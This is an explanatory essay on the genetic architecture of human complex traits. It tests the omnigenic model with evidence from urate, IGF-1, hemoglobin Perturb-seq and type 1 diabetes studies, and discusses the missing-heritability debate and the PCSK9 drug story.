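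Simons and colleagues found that their model fits the GWAS results for height and body mass index well. At the time, similarly large studies had found about seven times as many variants for height as for body mass index. *Population genetics and GWAS*, a short primer on the work, reports that in the model, most of this difference comes from the number of places in the genome where a mutation affects each trait. *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits* (2025) describes a newer model that uses mutation, chance and stabilizing selection to explain why traits differ in the number and size of their associations.

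Other evidence points to selection. *Widespread signatures of natural selection across human complex traits* estimates how effect size varies with frequency. Its typical result implies that variants with a frequency of 1 percent have, on average, about seven times the squared effect of variants at 50 percent. In *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, Koch and Sunyaev (2021) find growing evidence that much of this selection works through the variants' effects on traits other than the one under study.

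O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, call this effect flattening and tested it directly. They needed a measure of how evenly heritability is spread, because a plain count of variants treats a tiny effect and a huge one alike. Suppose four SNPs each supply a sixth of a trait's heritability, and 96 others share the remaining third. Pick a bit of heritability at random, and ask what share of the total comes from the SNP that supplied it. Two times out of three the answer is a sixth, and otherwise it is close to zero, so the average is about a ninth. The effective number of SNPs is the inverse, 9, although 100 SNPs affect the trait. For common variants, O'Connor and colleagues estimated these effective numbers:

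| Trait | Effective number of common SNPs |
|---|---|
| Red hair | 10 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 700 |
| Height | 3,600 |
| Schizophrenia | 14,000 |
| Number of children | 32,000 |

If selection flattens the distribution, heritability should be more concentrated among rarer variants, because selection limits their effect sizes less. In 15 traits with enough data, O'Connor and colleagues found that heritability was about four times more evenly spread among common SNPs than among SNPs with frequencies of 0.5 to 5 percent. They knew of no explanation other than selection.

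Selection should also limit the effect sizes of common variants, even in the most important parts of the genome. Conserved DNA, which has changed little over evolution, contributed 13 times as much heritability per SNP as the average. Nearly all of the excess came from more SNPs having effects, rather than from larger effects.

The effects of new mutations, which selection has not yet had time to remove, should be even more concentrated. O'Connor and colleagues used a mathematical model of evolution to calculate that these effects might be 30 to 600 times less evenly spread than those of common variants. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about the genes with the largest effects, and the data included no variants rarer than 0.5 percent. More than 100 genes could be critical to a trait if the true figure is 30, but far fewer if it is 600.

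### Telling the accounts apart

Flattening and the omnigenic model are compatible. Selection can limit what an important gene contributes, but it can't give an effect to a gene that has none, so it doesn't explain why thousands of genes affect a trait at all. Regulatory networks could explain that. Liu, Li and Pritchard expected selection to shrink the contributions of the most important genes in their 2018 preprint of the formal omnigenic model, *Trans effects on gene expression can drive omnigenic inheritance*. O'Connor and colleagues likewise think their results support the distinction between core and peripheral genes.

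The two accounts differ on which genes should top a GWAS list. If only network effects mattered, variants next to core genes should be among the strongest associations, because cis effects are usually much larger than trans effects. If selection is strong, the most critical genes may be missing from the top. O'Connor and colleagues examined 37 loci for inflammatory bowel disease where fine-mapping had identified a likely causal variant. They looked for genes in which people rarely carry disabling mutations, a sign of strong selection. None of the eight genes with a causal coding variant fit that description, compared with 12 of the 29 genes near a causal noncoding variant. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a coding variant common enough for a GWAS to find is usually in a gene whose damage the body can tolerate.

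Other findings would bear on whether core genes exist at all:

| Finding | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| The trans effects of a trait's variants converge on a limited set of genes | The omnigenic model |
| The trans effects spread over thousands of genes without converging | Wray's view, or a change in the general state of the cell |
| Many variants change gene activity in the relevant cells but have no effect on the trait | Neither; this would count against the strongest form of the omnigenic model |
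| Heritability keeps getting more concentrated as variants get rarer | Flattening by selection |

Researchers can look for convergence by adding up all the known trans effects on one gene's activity to get a score for each person. *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes* explains that if a gene is core, and most of the heritability of its activity comes from trans effects, the disease should usually be more strongly associated with this score than with variants near the gene.

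A stricter test would be to predict the effects of peripheral genes in advance. Researchers can turn down a peripheral gene in cells and measure how much the activity of each core gene changes. If they also know how each core gene affects the trait, they can use the equation to predict which way the trait should move in people who have a less active version of the peripheral gene, and roughly how far. No such prediction is possible if the trait has no core genes. Data of this kind have only recently become available for testing the model, although *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* already reports evidence for several of its central assumptions.

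## How has the omnigenic model fared in tests?

Researchers can test two claims of the omnigenic model separately. The first is that a trait has core genes, which account for only a small part of its heritability. The second is that most of the remaining heritability comes from variants that affect how those genes are regulated. Testing the first claim requires knowing a trait's core genes before looking at the GWAS results. Few diseases meet this requirement, so Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues studied three substances in the blood: urate, testosterone and IGF-1, a growth-related protein. The team included Jonathan Pritchard, one of the model's originators.

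### Urate

Urate is a waste product made when the body breaks down purines, which cells use to build DNA. Transporter proteins in the kidneys move it between the blood and the urine. Too much urate in the blood can cause gout by forming needle-like crystals in the joints. Biologists had already listed ten genes involved in this transport, and these are natural candidates for core genes.

The GWAS covered 318,526 white British participants in UK Biobank and found 222 independent associations with urate. Eight of the ten transport genes lay within 100,000 DNA letters of an association, and six of the ten strongest associations were that close to a transport gene. The other two genes encode proteins that don't carry urate themselves but supply one of the transporters with other molecules it needs. Earlier GWAS had helped to identify some of the transporters, so the list of genes was not completely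 independent of the test. Even so, few GWAS of diseases have identified the relevant biology this clearly.

Five more of the top associations lay near genes that control kidney and liver development, and these genes would count as master regulators under the model. One variant, in the gene HNF4A, changes how cells regulate one of the urate transporters.

To measure how much the core genes contribute, the team divided the genome into 1,701 blocks and estimated the heritability in each. The block containing the transporter gene SLC2A9 accounted for 20 percent of urate's SNP heritability. Apart from this gene, the core pathways for the three substances accounted for about 1 to 11 percent. Most of the remainder was spread almost evenly across the genome. The team estimated that about 12,000 common variants affect urate and about 4,000 affect testosterone, compared with 80,000 for height by the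 same method. A different method, which allowed for two typical effect sizes, gave figures about three times as high for the blood substances.

These estimates could overstate the core genes' share, because blocks average about 1.7 million letters and usually contain other genes, whose variants the team also counted toward the pathway. They could also understate it, because any undiscovered core gene counts as background.

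A share of around 10 percent fits Liu and colleagues' equation if the trans effects on different core genes are slightly coordinated. But it would also fit a trait with many undiscovered core genes, or one that the background variants affect without acting through core genes.

The background variants do seem to act in the expected organ, the kidney. SNPs in DNA with regulatory activity there contributed 29 times as much heritability as the average SNP. Regulatory DNA from other tissues contributed about 8 times the average, but most of this excess disappeared when the team left out DNA that is also active in the kidney. It is unknown whether the variants change the activity of the transporter genes. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues did not test this, because nobody had measured trans effects in enough kidney samples.

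### IGF-1 and testosterone

Growth hormone from the pituitary gland makes the liver release IGF-1, which then stimulates cells elsewhere to grow. The GWAS found 354 associations with its level in the blood. The team's enrichment figures imply that about 10 percent of all genes lie within 100,000 letters of one of them, which gives the numbers in the last column:

| Part of the IGF-1 system | Genes | Near an association | Expected by chance |
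|---|---|---|---|
| Release of growth hormone | 32 | 14 | 3 |
| Release of IGF-1 by the liver | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| IGF-1, its relatives and carrier proteins in the blood | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| One signaling pathway in the receiving cells (AKT) | 31 | 9 | 3 |

The AKT pathway acts only after IGF-1 reaches its target cells, so its genes probably affect IGF-1 levels through feedback. A second signaling pathway in the same cells showed no enrichment.

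Of the 61 genes in the pathway that makes steroid hormones, 31 lay near a variant associated with testosterone levels in men, women or both. But the two sexes shared almost none of their strongest associations, and the genetic correlation between male and female testosterone levels was about zero. In men, the brain monitors testosterone and adjusts how much the testes make. In women, about half of the testosterone comes from the adrenal glands, which this feedback doesn't control. A gene can therefore be core for testosterone in one sex and have no detectable effect on it in the other.

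The results for all three substances support the claim that core genes exist and contribute only modestly to heritability. But these substances are favorable test cases, because each has a small, well-studied set of genes involved in making, transporting or breaking it down, and schizophrenia may have no such set.

### Turning genes down one at a time

To test whether peripheral genes work through core genes, researchers need to know which genes regulate which. A method called Perturb-seq measures this by experiment.

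Researchers begin with cells that carry a modified form of CRISPR, which reduces a gene's activity without cutting the DNA. They add a mixture of guide molecules, each of which directs the CRISPR system to one gene, and give the cells time to adjust. Then they sequence the RNA in each cell separately to identify the gene its guide targeted and measure how active all the other genes are. By comparing the cells in which a given gene was targeted with the rest, researchers can estimate that gene's effect on every other gene, whether direct or through intermediates.

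The first published genome-wide data set of this kind used K562, a line of human leukemia cells. It covers 9,867 genes, with a median of 166 cells per gene.

### Predicting effects on hemoglobin

Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, a preprint of a study later published in *Nature*, used these data to test the model. They first looked for traits that K562 cells could help explain. Out of 468 traits, only those involving red blood cells had heritability concentrated in DNA that is accessible in K562, which makes sense because the leukemia began in precursors of red blood cells. The team focused on the average amount of hemoglobin in a red blood cell.

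HBA1 is a clear core gene for this trait because it encodes part of the hemoglobin molecule. If other genes influence the trait by regulating HBA1, their effects should be predictable. If turning down gene X in the cells lowers HBA1 activity, people with a disabled copy of X should have less hemoglobin per cell, and if it raises HBA1 activity, they should have more.

Ota and colleagues compared each gene's effect on HBA1 with its effect on hemoglobin in people, estimated from burden tests in about 450,000 UK Biobank participants. Across 9,498 genes, the two effects were correlated in the predicted direction (P = 3 × 10⁻⁷). Seven of the ten genes with the largest effects in people measurably changed HBA1 activity, all in the predicted direction. The correlation was stronger for HBA1 than for any other gene active in K562 cells, and effects on HBA1 did not predict traits unrelated to red blood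 cells.

This is good evidence that some genes affect hemoglobin through HBA1, but the relationship is weak. With so many genes, an ordinary correlation of about 0.05 would produce a P-value that low. Both measurements are noisy, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The team reduced the noise by adjusting each burden-test estimate using other information about the gene, such as where it is active. The pattern remained without this adjustment but was less significant.

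The team also checked how many of the 200 strongest regulators of HBA1 had significant associations with hemoglobin. The odds of a significant association in burden tests were 6.3 times as high for these regulators as for other genes, but the odds of being a GWAS hit were only 2.1 times as high. Assigning variants to the wrong genes can't fully explain the difference. Burden tests suit the comparison better, because a disabled copy of a gene resembles a knockdown and the test shows the direction of the effect. But Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain heritability from common variants, so the modest GWAS result is more relevant to the model.

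### From genes to programs to traits

HBA1 is only one gene, so Ota and colleagues then sorted genes into 60 programs, which are groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together. For each program, they tested whether its genes affect the trait and, separately, whether the genes that regulate the program do. They combined the strongest results into a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from genes to programs and from programs to the trait.

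Three processes dominate the graph for hemoglobin: hemoglobin synthesis, the cell cycle, and autophagy, in which a cell digests parts of itself, as red blood cells do to clear out their internal structures while maturing. For 43 of the 59 top genes, the graph correctly predicted whether losing a copy would raise or lower hemoglobin. Guessing would get about 30 right. The result held when each gene's effect was predicted from a model fitted without that gene.

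Such a graph can explain why the gene SUPT5H has a large effect on hemoglobin. SUPT5H activates hemoglobin synthesis and slows both autophagy and part of the cell cycle, and all three effects increase hemoglobin. People with a disabled copy therefore have one of the largest reductions in hemoglobin of any gene, and damage to SUPT5H can cause a form of thalassemia, an inherited anemia. The gene fits Liu and colleagues' description of a master regulator.

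The graph can also explain some pleiotropy. Most genes that affect both hemoglobin and the variation in red blood cell size push the two traits in opposite directions, because autophagy and the cell cycle do so too. The team correctly predicted this for 14 of 16 genes. Two exceptions, CAD and CALR, push both traits in the same direction, and the graph shows them affecting the two traits through different programs.

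One result fits the model less well. Genes that regulate the autophagy program affect hemoglobin, but the genes in the program have no effect on average. Ota and colleagues conclude that the activity of the program's genes reflects the amount of autophagy but does not control it. Liu and colleagues' equation requires peripheral effects to converge on the activity of particular core genes, but they may instead converge on a process in the cell. Xin He similarly suggested that variants could alter the general state of a cell.

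The results also depend on using the right cells. Regulation in K562 barely helped the team predict counts of lymphocytes or eosinophils, which are white blood cells, but it did help with IGF-1 levels and body mass index, apparently because genes that control cell division work similarly in many tissues. Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* describes the findings about blood cells as secondary to the method, which researchers can now apply to other cells. Data from other cells are starting to appear. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* reports a Perturb-seq experiment on 7,664 genes in about two million human CD4+ T cells, immune cells involved in many autoimmune diseases.

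### Adding up trans effects in type 1 diabetes

Researchers can also look for core genes without experiments on cells, by testing whether a score that sums the trans effects on a gene's activity is associated with a disease. *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes* used this method in 2023 on 4,964 Scots with type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and 7,497 without it.

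The trans effects came from a study of gene activity in the blood of 31,684 people. The team counted a variant only if it was more than 5 million DNA letters from the gene. They left out the immune region of chromosome 6 because it affects diabetes so strongly that almost any gene it regulates would look important.

Of about 4,100 gene scores, 309 were associated with diabetes at P < 10⁻⁶. Many of these genes probably don't affect the disease, because a variant that raises the risk of diabetes may also change the activity of dozens of unrelated genes, whose scores will then be associated with diabetes too. The team therefore required a P-value below 10⁻⁹ and a score that drew on the equivalent of more than five separate loci.

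Seven genes met this standard. The team added two more, STAT1 and FOXP3, under a looser standard because mutations in them were already known to cause rare forms of autoimmune diabetes. These two are therefore weaker evidence for the method than CTLA4, which was also a known cause but met the stricter standard. Seven of the nine genes affect regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. An ordinary GWAS of the same people would have pointed only to CTLA4.

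The direction of some effects conflicts with other evidence. People whose variants predict *higher* activity of FOXP3 or CTLA4 had a higher risk of diabetes, although losing the function of either gene causes the disease. These are two of the three genes on the list with the best independent evidence. The team's plausible but untested explanation is that the blood measurements combine different versions of each gene's RNA, which may have different effects.

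The scores also explain little of the genetic risk so far. The FOXP3 score accounts for about 2 percent of the risk outside the immune region, by the team's measure of how well a score separates patients from other people. If all nine scores were independent, together they would account for about 10 percent. This is probably an underestimate, because the blood study had tested only 10,317 SNPs for trans effects.

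Two later studies applied the method to other autoimmune diseases. *Genome‐Wide Aggregated Trans Effects Analysis Identifies Genes Encoding Immune Checkpoints* (Spiliopoulou, Iakovliev and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,400 people who had rheumatoid arthritis with 453,705 who did not, and identified several genes that restrain the immune system. *Discovery of core genes for systemic lupus erythematosus* (Iakovliev, Castellini-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to lupus. All three studies share some authors and concern diseases in which blood is a relevant tissue. A similar test for schizophrenia would need large studies of gene activity in the brain.

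### Learning core genes from a network

*Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* used machine learning to find core genes for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the colon. The team started with 379 genes in which mutations cause rare disorders with similar features. They trained a neural network to recognize similar genes from their GWAS signals, their activity in 72 tissues and cell types, and about four million known links between genes or their proteins. The team counted the original genes and the network's most confident predictions as core genes, 693 in total, and treated 16,117 others as peripheral.

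They then looked at existing experiments in which researchers had turned down 3,302 genes, one at a time, in a line of colon cancer cells. About a third of these knockdowns raised or lowered the activity of the core genes as a group, relative to the peripheral genes. Almost none did the same to randomly chosen sets of genes, or to the genes near GWAS hits for colitis. The team takes this as strong support for the idea that the effects of many genes converge on a small set.

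I would put less weight on this result. Genes with related functions tend to rise and fall together, but the statistical test treated each gene as independent evidence, so it could easily find a significant shift in any coordinated group. Random genes are a weak comparison because they are not coordinated, and a group of related genes with no role in colitis would be a better one.

The team's own results support the same conclusion. Core genes for schizophrenia and coronary artery disease also responded to about a third of the knockdowns in the same colon cells. The team concludes that core genes in general are central to regulation. But it is hard to see why schizophrenia genes would be central in colon cells unless large groups of related genes behave this way in most cells.

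The team also simulated what happens when two genes are overactive at once. The combined effect of two core genes often differed from the sum of their separate effects. If this is right, the model's equation is too simple, because it adds up the contributions of the core genes. However, the simulation was based on experiments on only 115 genes and involved much larger changes in activity than common variants cause. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues looked for interactions in real data, among the 77 variants most strongly associated with IGF-1, and found none.

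### Does nearly every active gene matter?

The model's boldest claim is that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells affects the trait. Gouy (2026) notes in the review *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* that only about 41 percent of the knockdowns in K562 measurably changed the activity of other genes. In the T cell experiment, 7,300 knockdowns produced 96,762 significant changes, or about 13 affected genes per knockdown. These numbers are lower limits, because a few hundred cells per gene are too few to reveal very small effects. But they don't support the idea that a change in one gene usually spreads through the whole network.

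In *Regulatory network topology and the genetic architecture of gene expression*, Aguirre, Spence, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 gene networks. They looked for the networks that best reproduced how the heritability of each gene's activity divides between cis and trans effects in blood samples from 1,497 people. The best matches had a few hub genes that regulate many others, and their genes formed modules, which are groups of genes connected mostly to each other.

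The team then compared three networks in which each gene had about eight direct regulators:

| Simulated network | Regulators of a typical gene, direct and indirect |
|---|---|
| Hubs and modules (closest to the real data) | 61 |
| Modules but few hubs | 413 |
| Neither | 589 |

In the most realistic network, the variants of a typical gene and of its regulators within two steps accounted for 91 percent of the heritability of the gene's activity. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that gene activity is less polygenic and more pleiotropic than researchers had thought, with fewer regulators per gene but the same regulators acting on many genes. The simulations leave out feedback loops and make every regulator equally strong, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

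Even as a rough guide, these figures fit poorly with the model's boldest claim. If each of the ten urate transport genes had 61 regulators, at most 610 genes would influence urate through them. The estimated 12,000 causal variants would then have to average about 20 per gene, or many of them would have to act in some other way. A trait with hundreds of core genes could still depend on most of the active genes if the core genes' regulators did not overlap too much.

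Gouy favors a modular version of the model, in which a variant's effects stay mostly within groups of related genes. The review also describes an attempt to build a quantitative version of the omnigenic model for yeast. The researchers followed regulatory effects through up to three steps and explained 50 percent of the heritable variance in gene activity. That is encouraging, but yeast is a single-celled organism, and gene activity is a much simpler trait than a human disease.

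More basically, researchers don't agree on which genes are core. *Inherited and somatic components in the pathogenetics of common diseases* points out that the model has no objective criteria for telling core genes from peripheral ones, and asks whether it should include signals between cells. Under Liu and colleagues' strict definition, FOXP3 and STAT1 would be peripheral because they act by regulating other genes. The diabetes team counts them as core and proposes widening the term to include master regulators. Signals between cells clearly matter for IGF-1 and testosterone, since hormones from one organ control how much another produces, but a Perturb-seq experiment on one type of cell cannot detect these signals.

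None of these studies measured how much of a trait's heritability passes through its core genes. For urate, researchers could test this by using knockdowns in kidney cells to predict how common variants affect urate levels in people. If the predictions accounted for most of the diffuse background of small effects, that would be strong evidence for the model. If they were accurate only for a few master regulators, the core genes would be real, but most of the heritability would still need another explanation.

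## Does a diffuse genetic basis rule out explaining a trait by its genes?

Geneticists can now account for most of a trait's heritability without knowing how any of the variants work. Whether that is enough depends on what they wanted to find out. NHGRI (2019), the genome institute of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote in a meeting summary that the missing heritability problem could be called solved if sequenced DNA recovered all the heritability estimated from relatives.

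### Three gaps

In *Three Legs of the Missing Heritability Problem*, Matthews and Turkheimer argue that reconciling family-based and DNA-based estimates would close only one of three gaps, which they call the heritability gap. The prediction gap is the difficulty of predicting a person's trait accurately from their DNA. The mechanism gap is the lack of any account of how small differences in DNA lead, step by step, to differences in the trait. In their view, the missing heritability problem remains until all three gaps have closed for the trait in question.

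For white blood cell count, the first gap has closed but the third remains. In UK Biobank, sequenced DNA accounts for all of the trait's heritability estimated from relatives, but this does not explain why one person's bone marrow makes more white cells than another's.

The prediction gap is partly a matter of sample size. *Open problems in human trait genetics* writes the first two gaps as a pair of inequalities:

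h²_PRS ≪ h²_SNP ≪ h²_twin

Here h²_PRS is the share of variance that an actual polygenic score explains. The gap in the left-hand inequality should shrink as larger studies estimate the effects better, and for height it has. In 2018 Matthews and Turkheimer wrote that the best way to predict someone's height was to average their parents' heights. In the simplest model, that average explains h⁴/2 of the variance, which is 32 percent for a heritability of 0.8, and somewhat more if tall people tend to marry each other. The 2022 scores explain 40 percent in people of European ancestry, so they now predict height about as well as the parental average does. Scores for schizophrenia are much further behind. Woodward and Kendler (2023), in *Polygene Risk Scores*, report that early scores based on about 3,000 patients explained 3 percent of the variance in risk, and that scores based on nearly 80,000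 patients explained only a little over 7 percent.

Predicting a trait perfectly from genes, or proving that a variant causes it, would still not explain how the genes produce it. Woodward and Kendler point out that people knew aspirin relieved headaches long before anyone knew how. Turkheimer (2019) uses red hair as an example in *Causation and Mechanism*. Suppose teachers gave red-haired children worse marks. The variants for red hair would then predict marks even between siblings, and editing those variants would change a child's marks. The variants would pass every test of causation, but a biologist who studied hair pigment would learn nothing about how children do at school.

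### The gloomy prospect

Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, expects the mechanism gap to stay open for most human behavior, a view known as the "gloomy prospect". He told the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in an interview, *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, that the phrase came from an opponent, the behavior geneticist Robert Plomin, and first referred to the environment. Twin studies had shown that siblings' separate experiences matter a great deal, and Plomin was sure that researchers would find out which ones, but they mostly failed. *Genome Wide Association Studies of Behavior are Social Science* (Turkheimer, 2012) describes a review of that research in which such experiences accounted for more than 50 percent of the variation between people, while the typical measured experience explained less than 2 percent. Turkheimer expected the search for genes to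 go the same way.

The argument depends on a distinction between weak and strong biologism. Weak biologism is the claim that everything people do depends somehow on their brains and genes. Nearly every scientist accepts this, and it is enough to make every kind of behavior heritable, including how much television people watch. Strong biologism is the claim that a specific biological event produces a specific characteristic, as an extra copy of chromosome 21 produces Down syndrome. Turkheimer complains that geneticists find evidence for the weak claim and present it as progress toward the strong one.

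Turkheimer's standard example is divorce. It is heritable, since people with more similar DNA are more likely to have the same marital status. Thousands of variants could contribute by slightly affecting how irritable people are, how much they drink or how young they marry. But no organ or pathway exists to produce divorce. Turkheimer calls this outcome heritability. He contrasts it with essence heritability, found in disorders such as Huntington's disease, where the observed disease corresponds to a recognizable genetic cause.

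Turkheimer compares such outcomes to a toy invented by Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of behavioral genetics. Balls fall through rows of pins, bounce left or right at each row, and collect in bins at the bottom. With ten rows there are eleven bins, and a ball can reach the fifth from the left by 210 different routes. Suppose a person's genes decide the bounce in five of the rows and chance decides it in the other five. Identical twins would share half of their bounces, so their final positions would have a correlation of 0.5. A twin study would then give a heritability of 50 percent, even though no pin has any special connection with the fifth bin.

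Turkheimer concludes that the balls in the fifth bin have essentially nothing in common, and that differences in complex human behavior generally have no causes. A reader of the essay objected that this confuses having no cause with having causes too tangled to measure. The objection is right, because the first pin affects where a ball lands. A ball that bounces left there has a 25 percent chance of reaching the fifth bin, compared with 16 percent for one that bounces right. But the balls in that bin do not all share a cause that other balls lack. This conclusion is weaker than Turkheimer's, but it still counts against trying to explain divorce by comparing the DNA of divorced people.

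Later evidence has weakened part of Turkheimer's 2012 argument. He doubted that GWAS results replicated, citing three early studies of height. By his count they had found 51 SNPs, of which eight appeared in two studies and two in all three. But low statistical power alone would produce this pattern. If 100 SNPs had real effects and each study had a 20 percent chance of detecting each one, about 49 would appear in at least one study, 10 in exactly two and one in all three. Larger samples later confirmed that the associations with height were real. Turkheimer also argued that the causes of behavior don't add up in any simple way, yet polygenic scores that simply add effects together do predict traits in new samples. However, these scores have not explained any behavior, which is mainly what he predicted.

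### Heterogeneity and complexity

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Craver, with Mikhail Dozmorov, Mark Reimers and Kenneth Kendler, replied to Turkheimer in *Gloomy Prospects and Roller Coasters*. They argue that a list of associated genes can fail to make sense for two independent reasons. One is heterogeneity, where a single label covers several conditions with different causes. The other is complexity, where one condition has many interacting causes.

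The philosopher Lauren Ross makes a similar distinction in *Explanation in Contexts of Causal Complexity*. She asks how many causes it takes to produce one case of a disease, and separately whether the causes are the same from case to case. Huntington's disease is simple on both counts, because one mutation produces it in nearly everyone who has the mutation and lives long enough. Phenylketonuria (PKU) takes two causes, a genetic inability to break down the amino acid phenylalanine and a diet that contains it. But both causes are the same in every patient, so the disease is easy to explain and a special diet prevents most of the harm. Having many causes per case is therefore less of an obstacle to explanation when the causes are the same from case to case, which they aren't in Galton's toy.

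Kendler invented a syndrome to show how heterogeneity can mislead researchers. As *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* retells it, patients with "LLR" are left-handed and have long noses and red hair. The syndrome would run in families and be modestly heritable, so a careless researcher might conclude that it had its own biology. But a twin study that examined the three features separately would show that they are genetically unrelated.

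Heterogeneity also weakens the signal in a GWAS. Suppose half the patients with a diagnosis have one condition and half have another, and a variant raises the risk of only the first. The difference in the variant's frequency between patients and healthy people is half as large as it would be if all the patients had the first condition. The variant explains about a quarter as much variance, so finding it takes about four times as many people.

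The remedy is to study single symptoms or more narrowly defined groups of patients. This may help with depression. *The genetics of depression* reports a SNP heritability of about 9 percent when many studies with differing definitions are combined, but 20 to 29 percent in one study of carefully assessed women whose depression began early and kept returning. Better measurement and more severe illness could also explain the higher figure, so it does not prove that depression is several diseases. Sometimes researchers need to merge diagnoses instead of splitting them. *Dissecting the shared genetic architecture of bipolar disorder, major depressive disorder* analyzed what those two disorders share with ADHD and found 350 loci. Many of the variants at these loci affect how synapses work.

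Complexity calls for maps of how genes and proteins interact. In *A method for estimating coherence of molecular mechanisms in major human disease*, Dozmorov, Cresswell and colleagues (2020), a group that included Craver, Reimers and Kendler, tried to measure how well the genes for a trait hang together. They took the genes that GWAS had linked to each of 116 traits and diseases. For every gene, they looked up which proteins its own protein interacts with, and counted how many of these partners came from genes on the same list and how many did not. A list is coherent if its genes have many partners on it and few elsewhere. They scaled the results so that 0 corresponds to randomly chosen genes and 1 to genes from well-understood pathways:

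| Trait or disease | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 1.01 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.91 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 |
| Alcohol dependence | 0.82 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.52 |
| Intelligence-related traits (average) | 0.41 |
| Major depression | 0.33 |

About 85 percent of the lists, including schizophrenia's, were significantly more coherent than random genes. The ranking mostly fits Turkheimer's intuitions, with metabolism near the top and intelligence near the bottom, although alcohol dependence is an exception. White blood cell count did no better than chance, even though its numerical gap has closed. This may be partly because the count combines several different kinds of cell.

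The scores are rough. "Obesity" had one of the highest, while another catalog entry, "obesity-related traits", had one of the low ones, so a score depends a lot on how the list was put together. Dozmorov and colleagues also assigned most variants to the nearest gene, which is often the wrong one. Height scored low too, although geneticists know a good deal about how bones grow. As Dozmorov and colleagues acknowledge, a low score could mean either that a trait has no coherent biology or that nobody has discovered it yet.

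Experiments can reveal more than a database here. The causal graph for hemoglobin, for example, traced many genes to a few processes in the cell. But this approach may not work for every trait. In *The Coherence Problem*, Reimers, Craver and colleagues (2019) outline four ways genes could contribute to a trait, and expect genetic studies to help reveal mechanisms in only two of them.

Aftab put the case for intermediate coherence to Turkheimer, who found it plausible but said the idea had always worked better in theory than in practice. Turkheimer's evidence included Spit for Science, a study of genes involved in alcohol use among 12,000 college students, which he said "didn't find anything". This is weak evidence because, by the earlier formula, a GWAS of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a variant only if the variant explains at least 0.33 percent of the variance, and almost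 no variants explain that much of the variance in behavior.

### Why shares of variance are not explanations

Both sides of this argument tend to talk about how much variance genes explain. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that dividing up the variance does not show how a trait comes about. He gave the example of two people building a wall. If they lay bricks separately, we can count each person's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each.

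The heritability of brain damage from PKU depends on the population. Where everyone eats ordinary food, differences in who suffers the damage are entirely genetic. If everyone had the PKU genotype but only some people kept to a low-phenylalanine diet, the same differences would be entirely environmental. The chemistry is the same in both populations, but the mix of genotypes and environments differs, and as *Diversity and its causes* summarizes Lewontin, that mix determines how the variance divides between genetic and environmental causes.

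A gene can therefore be essential to a trait and contribute nothing to its heritability. Building an arm takes many genes, but nearly everyone is born with two arms, and those who have fewer have usually lost one in an accident. The number of arms has a heritability of about zero, as Turkheimer notes, though nobody would call arms a product of the environment. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly separate statistical effects from the measurable factors behind them, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. This criticism is of the examples, and if anything it strengthens Lewontin's warning.

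Conversely, *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* observes that a doctor can know how cholesterol blocks arteries without knowing how much of the variation in heart disease is due to cholesterol. A variant can also teach biologists a lot about a mechanism while explaining hardly any variance. Most differences in finger number come from accidents, but according to *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence*, the rare inherited differences have helped identify the genes that build a hand.

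### PCSK9 and the search for drugs

The clearest practical example is PCSK9, the gene whose protein breaks down the receptors that clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 researchers in France found families in which mutations in the gene caused dangerously high cholesterol. If an overactive protein raised cholesterol, a disabled one should lower it, so a team in Texas looked for people with damaged copies of the gene. In 2006 the team reported on 3,363 Black Americans who had been followed for 15 years. The 2.6 percent who carried one of two disabling mutations had 28 percent less LDL cholesterol and an 88 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease.

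The second figure is imprecise, because there were only 85 carriers, one of whom developed the disease. But there is also evidence from 9,524 white Americans, 3.2 percent of whom carried a milder variant associated with 15 percent less LDL and a 47 percent lower risk.

These variants explain only about 2 percent of the variance in LDL cholesterol. A carrier rate of 2.6 percent means an allele frequency of about 1.3 percent, and the disabling mutations lower LDL by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so their share of the variance is 2 × 0.013 × 0.987 × 0.9² ≈ 0.02.

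Drug companies nevertheless developed antibodies that block the PCSK9 protein, and regulators approved the first two in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients with heart or artery disease who were already taking statins, the older cholesterol drugs, one of these antibodies lowered LDL by a further 59 percent. Over about two years, it reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by 15 percent. Although a variant's share of the variance depends on how many people carry it, patients can benefit from the drug without having an unusual version of PCSK9.

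Even a variant with a tiny effect can point to a powerful drug target. Statins block an enzyme made by the gene HMGCR. A common variant near that gene changes LDL by only about 2.5 milligrams per deciliter, while statins often lower it by 40 or more. The drug came first, but a GWAS would have identified the right gene.

To find out how general this is, Eric Minikel, Matthew Nelson and colleagues compared thousands of drug programs in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They counted a program as genetically supported if human genetic evidence linked the gene for the drug's target to the disease or to a similar trait. Supported programs were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from the first human trials to approval. If 10 percent of unsupported drugs succeeded, for example, 26 percent of supported ones would. For genes known from single-gene disorders, the ratio was 3.7.

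Success depended on how confident geneticists were that they had the right gene, and hardly at all on the size of the variant's effect or how common it was. A weak association therefore seems to be about as useful as a strong one once somebody has identified the responsible gene. The comparison is observational, and genetically supported targets may also be better understood in other ways. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small associations are too weak to be useful.

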